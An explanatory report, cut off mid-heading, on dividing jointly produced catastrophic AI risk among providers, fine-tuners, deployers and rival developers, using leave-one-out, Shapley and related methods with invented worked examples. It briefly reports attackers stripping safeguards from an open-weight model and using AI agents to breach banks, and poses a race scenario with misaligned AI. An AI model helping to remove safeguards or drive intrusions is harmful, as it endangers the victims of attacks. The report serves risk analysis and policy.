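# Attributing shares of jointly produced catastrophic risk to individual AI actors

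## How AI actors produce catastrophic risk together

Risk attribution divides a risk that several parties produce together into a share for each. Banks use it to decide how much of the capital they hold against losses to assign to each trading desk, and game theorists have studied the general problem since the 1950s. In artificial intelligence, the risk is the chance of a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that disables a country's power grid or a pandemic that someone starts with an AI system's help. More than one party would usually contribute to such an event. One company might train the model, a second adapt it, and a third connect it to the internet, before a criminal uses it.

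Three methods are commonly used to divide a joint risk among actors. Leave-one-out attribution assigns each actor the amount by which the risk would fall without it. Shapley values average an actor's contribution over every order in which the actors could join. Euler allocation starts from how fast the total risk grows as an actor increases its activity. The methods often give the same actor different shares, and sometimes the shares don't add up to the total risk. These problems arise mostly from how the actors' contributions combine.

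### A supply chain and a pair of rivals

In March 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model that writes software. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company compared several base models (general models that others can build on) and chose Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters and comes from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor trained it further on a large body of code, and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The finished model can edit files, search the web and run shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer directly). A third company, Fireworks AI, hosted the platform through which Cursor used Kimi K2.5, according to a Moonshot statement reproduced by Willison (2026).

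Composer 2 is an ordinary commercial product, and the roles behind it are typical. Moonshot is the base-model provider. Cursor is both the fine-tuner, which trains an existing model further for a purpose, and the deployer, which puts the finished system to work. In other supply chains, these roles belong to separate companies. The EU's AI Act has similar roles, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists as model providers, system providers and deployers. However, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the company in the middle that adapts a model, and calls the Act's deployer the "user". A company's role can also change. Under the Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a system becomes a provider, as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out. An "actor" is any party whose share of the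 risk someone wants to know, which includes companies in all these roles, rival developers, and AI agents that work in groups.

Rival developers can contribute to the same risk without a contract or shared product between them. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US House committee describes an example. The American model Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release because of its skill at hacking. Five months later, according to the report, an American developer found that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break in, at a comparable level. Zhipu had published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so anyone could run a copy. The committees put the cost of removing its safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. They were arguing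 for less American reliance on Chinese models, and the comparison covers only one skill. Still, if the comparison is right, an attacker who needs that skill could get it from either developer's model.

### Three ways contributions combine

The joint risk is the total risk that all the actors produce together. Dividing it among them requires more information than the total. A risk function, written v(S), gives the level of risk for every group S of the actors if only that group were active. Two actors make four groups, counting the empty one, and three actors make eight. Most of these groups never exist by themselves, so their risk levels are estimates about situations nobody has observed. These estimates also depend on the baseline, which is whatever the calculation puts in a missing actor's place.

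Take two actors, and measure risk in chances per 10,000 per year. The useful comparison is between the risk they produce together and the sum of what each would produce alone. The difference is their interaction term, the part of the risk that appears only when both are present. (It can be negative.)

| How the risks combine | A alone | B alone | A and B | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
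| Additive | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Substitutable | 6 | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| Complementary | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |

Small risks are approximately additive when they are independent. Suppose two laboratories each train a model on their own machines, and the danger is that a laboratory loses control of its own model. If one accident makes the other neither more nor less likely, annual chances of 2 in 10,000 and 3 in 10,000 give a total of about 5 in 10,000. The exact total is 4.9994 in 10,000, because both accidents could happen in the same year. Independence is a strong assumption for real competitors. If each laboratory cuts corners to keep up with the other, the two together produce more risk than the sum of what each would produce alone.

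The Zhipu case is an example of substitutable risk. Suppose a fixed number of people are willing to attempt a catastrophic attack, and either of two models would serve them equally well. The risk is then 6 whether one model or both are on the market, so neither developer can lower it by withdrawing alone. Real substitution is seldom this complete. A second model that is cheaper, or that anyone can download, may draw in attackers who could not have used the one its maker held back, and the joint risk then rises somewhat above 6.

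Risk is complementary when the actors are dangerous mainly in combination. In the autumn of 2026, for example, an attacker broke into South Korean banks by combining the products of several companies. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the breaches exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions, a serious crime but far from a catastrophe. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, whose findings Lee (2026) summarised in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, the attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that probes networks for weaknesses on its own, and ran it mainly on a model from the developer DeepSeek. The tool needed a model to drive it, the model needed something to connect it to the banks' networks, and both needed a person with a motive. The same attacker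 also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and a third developer's model, Grok 4.6, in separate sessions of the coding tool Claude Code. If either model could have driven ARTEX equally well, DeepSeek's contribution was complementary to the tool's and substitutable for the other developers'.

Complementary risk is easy to miss in a supply chain. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) write that the contributions of AI components mix "like a blended soup", unlike Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when joined. Given only a fine-tuned model, an outsider cannot easily tell what came from the base model and what came from later training. Hopkins and colleagues also describe interactions that are hidden from the companies involved. A company usually knows its direct suppliers but may not know that two of them used the same dataset, and components that look harmless individually can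 amplify harm when combined. Reed and colleagues add that such a risk may not appear until the last company in the chain deploys the system. A developer could therefore test its own component honestly, find little wrong, and still be part of a large joint risk.

### A three-actor example

The numbers in this example are invented, describe no real companies, and serve only to compare the methods. A base provider releases a general model, a fine-tuner trains it to find flaws in software, and a deployer gives it tools to act on computer networks. Risk is again measured in chances in 10,000 of a catastrophe per year.

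| Active actors | Risk v(S) | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|
| Base provider | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuner | 0 | 0 |
| Deployer | 0 | 0 |
| Base provider and fine-tuner | 4 | 3 |
| Base provider and deployer | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-tuner and deployer | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 10 | 5 |

Every group without the base provider has a risk of 0, because the other two then have no model to train or deploy. This assumes that no other company's base model would replace the missing one. The Zhipu case suggests that such an assumption could easily fail.

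To find the interaction term of a group, take the group's risk and subtract the interaction terms of all the smaller groups inside it. For a single actor there is nothing to subtract, so the base provider's term is 1. The base provider and fine-tuner together produce 4, of which the base provider would produce 1 alone and the fine-tuner 0, and this leaves 3. For the base provider and deployer the sum is 2 − 1 − 0 = 1. All three actors produce 10. Subtracting the 1, the 3 and the 1 leaves 5, the part of the risk that exists only when the general model, the special training and the tools come together. In symbols, with m(S) for the interaction term of group S:

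m(S) = v(S) − the sum of m(T) over every smaller group T inside S

Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. They always add up to the joint risk, here 1 + 3 + 1 + 5 = 10. Only 1 of the 10 belongs to a single actor. The other 9 belong to combinations of actors, and better measurement would not show whose they are, because every actor in a combination is necessary to its dividend. A method of attribution is in effect a rule for dealing with those 9.

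### Four questions in the word "responsible"

Asking which company is responsible for an AI risk can mean asking about any of four kinds of responsibility. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish them in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, drawing on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. An actor is causally responsible if it helped to bring something about. It is to blame only if it also could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and fell short of a moral duty or standard of care. Legal liability has its own tests. Negligence, for example, requires that the actor owed the victim a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused the kind of harm the duty was meant to prevent. The fourth kind consists of duties that come with a role, such as the duty to test a system before selling it, and these apply whether or not anything has gone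 wrong.

Leave-one-out attribution, Shapley values and Euler allocation all measure causal contribution and none of the other three. They estimate how much each actor contributed, whereas the framework of Porter and colleagues only identifies whether an actor is a cause. Porter and colleagues chose this approach to avoid disputes about which cause matters most.

The four kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Porter and colleagues note that only the negligent safety driver carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. On their account, an AI agent can be a cause of harm yet bear neither blame nor liability, because it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person. Conversely, *What's my role?* (2024) points to vicarious responsibility, where one party answers for another without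 having contributed causally. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability. The two positions are consistent if somebody must have caused the harm but the party that pays, typically an employer, can be somebody else.

Duties to reduce risk follow causal shares even less closely. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns tasks to whoever has the information, capability or opportunity to act on a problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave primary responsibility for most risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, although standards bodies do not train or deploy models. Brown observes in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) that a small company selling an AI service may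 lack the access or skill to fix its problems, however much the company adds to the danger. Reed and colleagues would have regulators weigh an actor's causal contribution together with its knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm.

The questions also differ in timing. A joint risk of 10 in 10,000 per year exists even in years without a catastrophe, which on average are 999 out of 1,000. Liability, as Porter and colleagues define it, requires a harm that has occurred, and that harm has one particular history. If attackers in the three-actor example used the base model just as its provider released it, the fine-tuner and the deployer contributed nothing to the harm, even though most of the risk existed only because of them. The history can also be hard to establish. About a week after the Korean breaches, CrowdStrike could name the models involved, but the police, by Lee's account, could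 not yet say whether they were looking for one person or a group.

### What the shares are for

Whether the shares must add up to the joint risk, a property called full allocation, depends on how they will be used. A regulator might forbid any developer to add more than 2 in 10,000 to the yearly risk. To enforce that limit, it needs only a figure for the developer it is assessing, not the sum over all developers. The shares must add up if the individual limits are parts of an overall risk budget. If they left out some of the joint risk, every actor could stay within its limit while the total exceeded the budget.

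Whether the charges on AI actors should add up to the joint risk depends on what the charges are for. A levy that finances a compensation fund should raise enough to cover the expected losses, so the actors' shares must add up to the whole risk. If the levy is meant to change behaviour, each actor should pay for the extra risk that its own decisions create, and those amounts need not add up to the joint risk. A lawsuit usually has one sum of damages to divide, so shares totalling 80% would leave the victims short and shares totalling 130% would overpay them, although some legal rules let a victim collect the full sum from a single defendant.

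Sometimes researchers divide an incident among companies only to avoid counting it more than once. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risks that companies had disclosed to investors. For the results by company, they split each incident equally among its deployers, or among the system's providers if they could identify no deployer. The equal split keeps the totals right but doesn't estimate who contributed more. Each company's share also depends on which companies are included. Allmendinger and colleagues left out companies that had supplied only a component, such as the general-purpose model inside another firm's product, and found that including them would have added 53 incidents.

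## Choosing the actors, the baseline and the measure of risk

Before applying any formula, an analyst has to decide which parties count as actors, what replaces a missing actor, and how to measure the risk. Each decision can change the shares greatly. In the three-actor example, the base provider's leave-one-out contribution is 10 if nothing replaces its model, but only 3 if a good rival model does.

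### Counting the actors

The number of frontier AI developers is debatable. A contributor to the online discussion *marginal risk is bs* puts it at three to ten, "depending on how you count". If the risk were split equally, each company's share would be a third on the lowest count and a tenth on the highest.

An actor's measured contribution also depends on whether "actor" means a company, a model or a single release. Suppose one company sells two models, either of which would let attackers do everything they want, and no rival sells anything comparable. Removing only one model doesn't change the risk, so each model has a leave-one-out contribution of 0. The company's leave-one-out contribution is the whole risk, because removing the company removes both models.

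Shapley values depend on the unit too, because they split each interaction term equally among the actors in it. In the three-actor example, the fine-tuner and the deployer, as separate companies, together carry half of the 3 that the fine-tuner produces with the base provider, half of the 1 that the deployer produces with the base provider, and two thirds of the 5 that needs all three. That makes 1.5 + 0.5 + 3.33 = 5.33 of the joint risk of 10. If one company does both jobs, as Cursor does, all the risk beyond the base provider's own 1 becomes a single term of 9 between two actors. The merged company carries half of that, 4.5, which is less than the two separate companies carried for the same products.

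*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) examines the reverse case, in which data suppliers register under several names. If two suppliers are both necessary, each has a share of 1/2, but one that registers as two suppliers gets 2/3. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that when contributions are substitutable, a supplier that copies its data and registers twice never lowers its total Shapley share and may raise it. Data suppliers receive money for their shares, so they gain by splitting, whereas a company that pays for its share of a risk would usually rather count as one actor. But splitting sometimes lowers a share. In a voting game in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014), a player's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when it splits into two players and falls to 1/6 when it splits into five.

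A regulator therefore needs rules about who counts as an actor. Allmendinger and colleagues base their rules on the EU's AI Act. A platform whose own AI answers the public is a deployer, but someone who uses a system privately is not. If the reports mention only a category of people, such as "scammers", they record the deployer as unknown.

The units can also be components of an AI system rather than parties. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) divide the expected harm from an AI system among its datasets, hardware and models. They call this an operational split and do not claim that the three are causally independent. Their calibration procedure includes any interaction effects in the three amounts, so the amounts roughly add up to the total but do not show how much of the harm came from a combination.

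It is hard to decide whether to count attackers as actors. Suppose every catastrophe in the three-actor example would be a deliberate attack. The attackers are then necessary to every part of the risk, and adding them as a fourth actor puts one more member into each interaction term. Their Shapley share is 1/2 + 3/3 + 1/3 + 5/4 = 3.08, which leaves 6.92 for the three companies. An explanation of where the risk comes from is incomplete without the attackers. But a compensation fund could hardly collect from them, and would fall almost a third short if it charged the companies only 6.92.

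Governments and safety bodies can have negative contributions, because their work lowers the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median forecast was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies defended their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) and the law required DNA-synthesis companies to screen their customers and orders.

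In that order, AI adds 0.95 percentage points and the safeguards remove 0.85. The order matters because jailbreak defences would have little to prevent if the AI could not help. Crediting companies and governments separately would require two more forecasts, each with only one of the safeguards in place. If safety bodies receive a credit of 0.85, the charges on AI developers can total 0.95 although AI has raised the remaining risk by only 0.1, and a compensation fund would then collect far more than it needs.

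### What takes a missing actor's place

The three-actor example assumed that nothing would replace the base provider's model, so removing the provider reduces the joint risk from 10 to 0. Suppose instead that the fine-tuner and the deployer would switch to a rival's slightly less suitable model, bringing the joint risk back to 7. The base provider's contribution is then 10 − 7 = 3. A third baseline keeps the provider but assumes it is careful. It might, for example, train the model to refuse dangerous requests and check who uses it. If the joint risk would then be 4, another invented number, the provider's contribution is 10 − 4 = 6.

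| What replaces the base provider | Remaining risk | Leave-one-out contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 |
| A careful version of the same company | 4 | 6 |
| The next-best rival model | 7 | 3 |

All three results are correct. The 10 measures how much of the risk depends on having a base model of this kind at all. The 3 measures what the company would achieve by withdrawing. The 6 is the part of the risk that the company could avoid while staying in business, so it comes closest to blame, although somebody has to decide what level of care to expect. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this type of baseline for AI agents, comparing the risk of their actions with that of a set of safe actions.

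Leave-one-out attribution needs only one new number when the baseline changes. A method that uses the whole risk function needs more, because the rival's model must replace the base provider's in every group without that provider. The fine-tuner alone no longer has a risk of 0, since it could fine-tune the rival's model. The empty group now has the risk that the rival's model poses by itself. The Shapley values then add up to the joint risk minus the empty group's risk, which is not attributed to any of the three actors.

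Researchers met the same problem when they used Shapley values to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. A program that scores loan applications cannot run without a figure for income, so "removing" income means replacing it with another figure. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), choosing zero, the mean or the median can "fundamentally shift the attribution logic". *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) criticises the method more broadly. People justify the Shapley value by a theorem that it is the only method with certain desirable properties, but the theorem applies after someone has chosen the risk function. Different ways of setting up the calculation give very different results, and some assign influence to inputs that the model never uses. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) recommends reporting the baseline with the attribution,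 which would be a sensible rule for AI risk too.

For AI models, the baseline is often a point in time. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four baselines: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Companies also choose different dates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind compares cyber risk with the risk in a world without generative AI, whereas OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

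A baseline that is updated to include each new model can hide a large total risk. Suppose ten models appear one after another, and each adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk that already exists. Each model adds only 1 in 10,000 compared with the models already on the market, but the ten together add 10 in 10,000 compared with a world without AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern, in which each model looks safe enough while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable.

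The world without AI is also becoming harder to observe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers are adopting AI in ways that outsiders cannot easily see, so records of recent attacks no longer show what attackers could do without it. Experiments can supply a baseline for particular skills. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. Of those who had only the internet, 6.6% completed the three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI models from mid-2025, a difference that was not statistically significant. Estimating the chance of an epidemic from a baseline for a few laboratory tasks still takes judgement.

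### Probabilities, losses and rates

Suppose actor A has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs $10 billion, and actor B independently has a 0.01% chance of causing one that costs $1 trillion.

| Measure | A | B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident in a year | 1% | 0.01% | 99% |
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $100 million | 50% |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.1% of years | $9 billion | $100 billion | 8% |

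Expected loss is the chance of an accident multiplied by its cost, and here it is the same for A and B. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst years, in this case the worst one in a thousand. A tenth of those years contain B's accident and the rest contain A's, so the average loss is 0.1 × $1 trillion + 0.9 × $10 billion, or $109 billion, most of it from B. Anyone worried mainly about events from which a society might not recover has reason to prefer expected shortfall, or the chance of a loss above some high limit.

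The choice of risk measure makes a practical difference for cyber risk. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the expected harm from cyberattacks. About 73% of that comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where each crime is small. California's law SB 53, by contrast, defines catastrophic risk by a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so these crimes would contribute almost nothing to it.

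Another drawback of probabilities is that, for independent sources, they add up almost exactly when they are small, as in the earlier example of two laboratories, but not when they are large. Suppose one source has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years and another has a 20% chance. The chance of escaping both is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the joint risk is 44%, not 50%. Leave-one-out attribution gives the sources 24 and 14 percentage points, which add up to only 38.

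Hazard rates solve this particular problem. A hazard rate h is the expected number of catastrophes per unit of time, and for events that strike independently at a steady rate it is related to the probability p by

h = −ln(1 − p), or equivalently p = 1 − e^(−h)

The two sources have rates of 0.357 and 0.223 per decade. These rates add up to 0.580, which converts back to a probability of 44%. The method works because the chances of avoiding a catastrophe from each source multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. *Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows a related model from insurance, the compound Poisson process, which treats the number of catastrophes separately from the size of each loss. In this model, the rates of independent sources add even if their catastrophes differ greatly in size.

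Converting probabilities to hazard rates does not remove the interactions between actors. In the three-actor example, the joint risk is 10 in 10,000 per year as a probability and 10.005 in 10,000 as a rate. About 9 in 10,000 of that rate still comes only from these interactions.

### SaferAI's study of cyber risk

Logarithms can also help when a risk is a product of several factors. The fullest example comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. In December 2025 Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine attack scenarios. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies, with data theft, ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure in between. In each scenario, the expected damage per year is

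number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack's chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of completing each step, such as gaining access and then moving through the victim's network. Each probability assumes that the previous step succeeded.

Murray and colleagues first estimated the factors for a baseline in which AI gives attackers negligible help. They then repeated the estimates for attackers with the best AI of autumn 2025, and for attackers with a stronger AI that could solve the hardest tasks the researchers used from two hacking benchmarks. For one scenario, ransomware against small companies, nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates in a Delphi study, in which experts estimate separately, discuss their reasons, and then estimate again. One scenario could require 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other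 eight the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity professionals. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

With the best AI of the time, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Part of that fall seems to be an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates, which lowered the averages.

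To divide the increase among the four factors, the researchers computed Shapley values on the logarithm of the risk. Let B be a factor's value at the baseline and U its value with AI. Because the risk is a product, switching that factor from B to U multiplies the risk by U/B, whichever other factors have already switched. On a log scale, the switch adds log(U/B) every time. A Shapley value averages a contribution over every order, and the average of identical numbers is the number itself:

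Shapley value of a factor = log(U/B)

Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and makes each successful attack ten times as damaging. The risk grows twentyfold, and since log 20 = log 2 + log 10, the number of attackers accounts for 23% of the growth and the damage per attack for 77%. Dividing the increase in dollars gives different shares. If the baseline damage is $1 million, the increase is $19 million: $1 million from the extra attackers alone, $9 million from the greater damage per attack alone, and $9 million from the interaction between the two. Splitting the interaction equally gives 29% and 71%. The logarithmic method has no interaction term because it divides rates of growth instead of dollars. It also requires every factor to have a baseline above zero. In the original three-actor example, removing the base provider leaves a risk of 0, which has no logarithm.

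No factor dominated across the nine scenarios. A factor that mattered greatly in one scenario could matter little in another, or even reduce the risk. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest influence. The reported percentages don't always total 100%, because Murray and colleagues divided each factor's value by the sum of the absolute values. If one factor adds 0.6 and another subtracts 0.2, they appear as 75% and −25%, which total 50%. In the espionage scenario with the AI of 2025, all four factors fell, so the percentages represent a decrease in risk.

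The study divides risk among factors rather than companies. It assumes that every attacker has unrestricted access to AI of a given ability, whoever made it. If half of an increase in risk came from a larger number of attackers, we still would not know whose model had attracted them or whether they would otherwise have used another. A single developer's model could raise all four factors.

Newer models have not closed this gap. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, then break the total down by attack type and attacker skill. They also scale the result by how openly a company releases its model, which resembles comparing the company with a more careful version of itself. They estimate that a company would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a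 year. The scaling figures are their own assumptions, and the calculation doesn't vary which developers are active. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts come closer to a risk function because they give levels of risk with and without certain contributions, namely an AI capability and a package of safeguards. However, they don't include any company as a separate contribution.

### How uncertain the inputs are

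In the ransomware scenario, the only one that both groups estimated, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying these quantities compounds the gaps, so if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were all 70% lower, their product would be about 37 times lower.

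Forecasts of biological risk vary even more. Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, including specialists in virology and biosecurity, for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The same forecasters had expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the laboratory tasks, about five times the actual figure. Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey.

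The effect of this uncertainty on the shares depends on whether the same errors affect all the estimates. In the earlier example of a base provider with a rival, the provider's contribution was 10 − 7 = 3. Suppose both numbers could be wrong by up to 50% in either direction. If they are wrong by the same percentage, because somebody misjudged the number of attackers, the contribution lies between 1.5 and 4.5 but is always 30% of the joint risk. If the errors are independent, the contribution could be anything from 5 − 10.5 = −5.5 to 15 − 3.5 = 11.5, so even its sign is uncertain.

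Both kinds of error affect the estimates by Anterola and colleagues. They start from a global cost of cybercrime of $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An error in that figure would change every dollar estimate in proportion but leave the shares unchanged, including the 73% from common crimes. The $67.9 billion estimate also leaves out the effect of AI on defence, which could change the shares. If defenders' AI prevented 75% of the added harm from common fraud and malware, the total would fall to $30.7 billion and those crimes' share from 73% to about 40%.

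Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, warn that the number of possible correlations grows faster than the model itself. Five uncertain quantities have ten pairs that may be correlated, and ten have 45. Most current models assume that the quantities are independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Researchers also can't check the results against past AI catastrophes, because there have been none. One partial test is to repeat the Shapley calculation with different experts' estimates and see whether the factors stay in the same order of importance. A stable order shows that the model is consistent, but the experts could still all be wrong in the same way.

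## Leave-one-out attribution: the risk with and without one actor

In the notation of the risk function, with N for the full group of actors, the leave-one-out contribution of actor i is

v(N) − v(N without i)

In the three-actor example, the joint risk is 10 in 10,000 per year. If nothing replaces the base provider's model, the base provider contributes the whole 10. Without the fine-tuner, the risk is 2, so the fine-tuner contributes 8. Without the deployer, the risk is 4, so the deployer contributes 6. These contributions add up to 24, although the joint risk is only 10.

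### Why the contributions can exceed the total

Removing an actor removes every interaction term that involves that actor. Over the whole calculation, a term that involves two actors therefore disappears twice, once for each actor, and a term that involves three disappears three times.

| Source of the risk | Interaction term | Times counted | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base provider alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
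| Base provider and fine-tuner | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Base provider and deployer | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Total | 10 | | 24 |

Leave-one-out contributions can sum to more than the total risk. The excess is larger when more of the risk is complementary and when that risk requires more actors. If a catastrophe required ten companies, so that any one of them could prevent it by withdrawing, each would contribute 100% of the risk and the contributions would sum to 1,000%.

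Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic to calculate the attributable fraction, the proportion of cases of a disease that would not have occurred without some exposure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly rate of lung cancer per 10,000 people is 1 among those who neither smoke nor work with asbestos, 5 among those who only work with asbestos, 10 among those who only smoke, and 50 among those who do both. Of the 50 cases in the last group, 45 would not have occurred without smoking and 40 would not have occurred without asbestos, so the attributable fractions are 90% and 80%. Both are correct, although they add up to 170%, because 36 of the 50 cases need both exposures and count towards both fractions. As attributable fractions, the contributions of the three AI actors are 100%, 80% and 60%.

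### When the contributions almost vanish

Substitutable risk causes the opposite problem. Imagine three developers, each 80% likely to build an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has a 10% chance of aligning its system, which means giving it goals that would keep it from killing everyone. The first system this powerful decides the outcome, because an aligned one would prevent later misaligned ones. Each developer is equally likely to be first.

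| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Total risk | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

Removing any one of the three developers lowers the risk by 2.88 percentage points, so that is each developer's leave-one-out contribution. The three contributions add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total risk. The sum is this small because most of the risk is already there with one developer, and leave-one-out counts only what each developer adds to the risk from the other two.

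Using hazard rates, which add up when risks are independent, only partly solves the problem here. The total rate is 2.23 and each developer contributes 0.24, so the three contributions still account for only about a third of the total. The developers' risks are not independent, because whoever finishes first determines the outcome for the other two.

Each of the three developers would add about a third of the total risk if the risks were small and independent, but not when they are as large as these. If each developer in the example were 1% likely to build the system instead of 80%, their contributions would add up to 99% of the total. Even small risks may not divide this way if they are correlated. Developers use similar technology, and if one shared flaw would make all their systems fail together, removing any single developer would change nothing.

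The calculation also assumes that the other two developers would behave the same way without the third. Two developers might find it easier than three to agree on a slower pace. If such an agreement made each of them only 40% likely to build the system, the total risk without the third developer would be 57.6%, and the third developer's contribution would be 31.68 percentage points instead of 2.88.

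In AI policy, a leave-one-out contribution is usually called marginal risk. Some critics of the idea compare an AI developer to a biology laboratory with poor security and a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argue that a second careless laboratory would not excuse the first. The second laboratory also hardly changes the first one's marginal risk, because small independent risks nearly add up. Williams and colleagues reason similarly that if one model has a 1% chance of causing loss of control over AI, two such models could double the risk. A company's marginal risk becomes small only if other companies would cause much the same harm without it.

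Another objection is that a developer can keep every measured increase small by advancing at the same speed in smaller steps. If a limit allows each release to add 2 in 10,000 to the risk, the developer can split an upgrade that adds 6 in 10,000 into three releases. A limit on the increase per year would prevent this, but it would also have to account for the number of developers.

### Parfit's case against equal shares

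Dividing the total equally avoids both problems, because the three shares always add up to it. But the philosopher Derek Parfit listed equal division first among five "mistakes in moral mathematics" in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He tested it on rescues, where each rescuer is assigned a share of the benefit.

A hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Five people are available, but one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people single-handed. If all five go to the mine, an equal split credits each with saving 20 lives. By that measure, the fifth person should join the others, since 20 is more than 10. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so the ten people elsewhere die needlessly. In a second version, only four people are available, and one of them could save 50 lives elsewhere.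 The equal share is now 25, which makes leaving look better, but if that person leaves, all hundred miners die.

Leave-one-out contributions give the right answer in both versions. The fifth rescuer's contribution is 0 in the first, and each of the four rescuers' contributions is 100 in the second. Those four contributions add up to 400 lives, although only 100 people were in danger. Parfit did not regard this as an objection, because each of the four does save a hundred lives with the help of the other three. Double counting is harmless if the purpose is to decide what one person should do.

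Parfit worried more about cases in which the measure gives every person a contribution of zero. In one case, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed. Neither shooter made a difference, given what the other did, so it seems that neither acted wrongly, which Parfit called absurd. He kept the leave-one-out measure for single acts but added that an act can also be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. The relevant group is the smallest one that would have prevented the harm if all its members had acted differently.

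The same subtraction gives a group's contribution when all its members are removed at once. For the three developers, removing one lowers the risk by 2.88 points, removing two by 17.28 and removing all three by 89.28. An analyst who calculated only the effect of removing one developer would miss nearly all of the risk.

Parfit recognised that there can be more than one smallest group. If five people stand on the platform and four are enough for the rescue, no single person makes a difference, but the rescue fails if any two step off, so each of the ten possible pairs is a smallest group. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Any four of the mines could have prevented the cancer by protecting the worker, but fewer than four could not. Group contributions show that the mines caused the harm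 together, but not how much of it to attribute to each mine.

### One oil company removed from the climate

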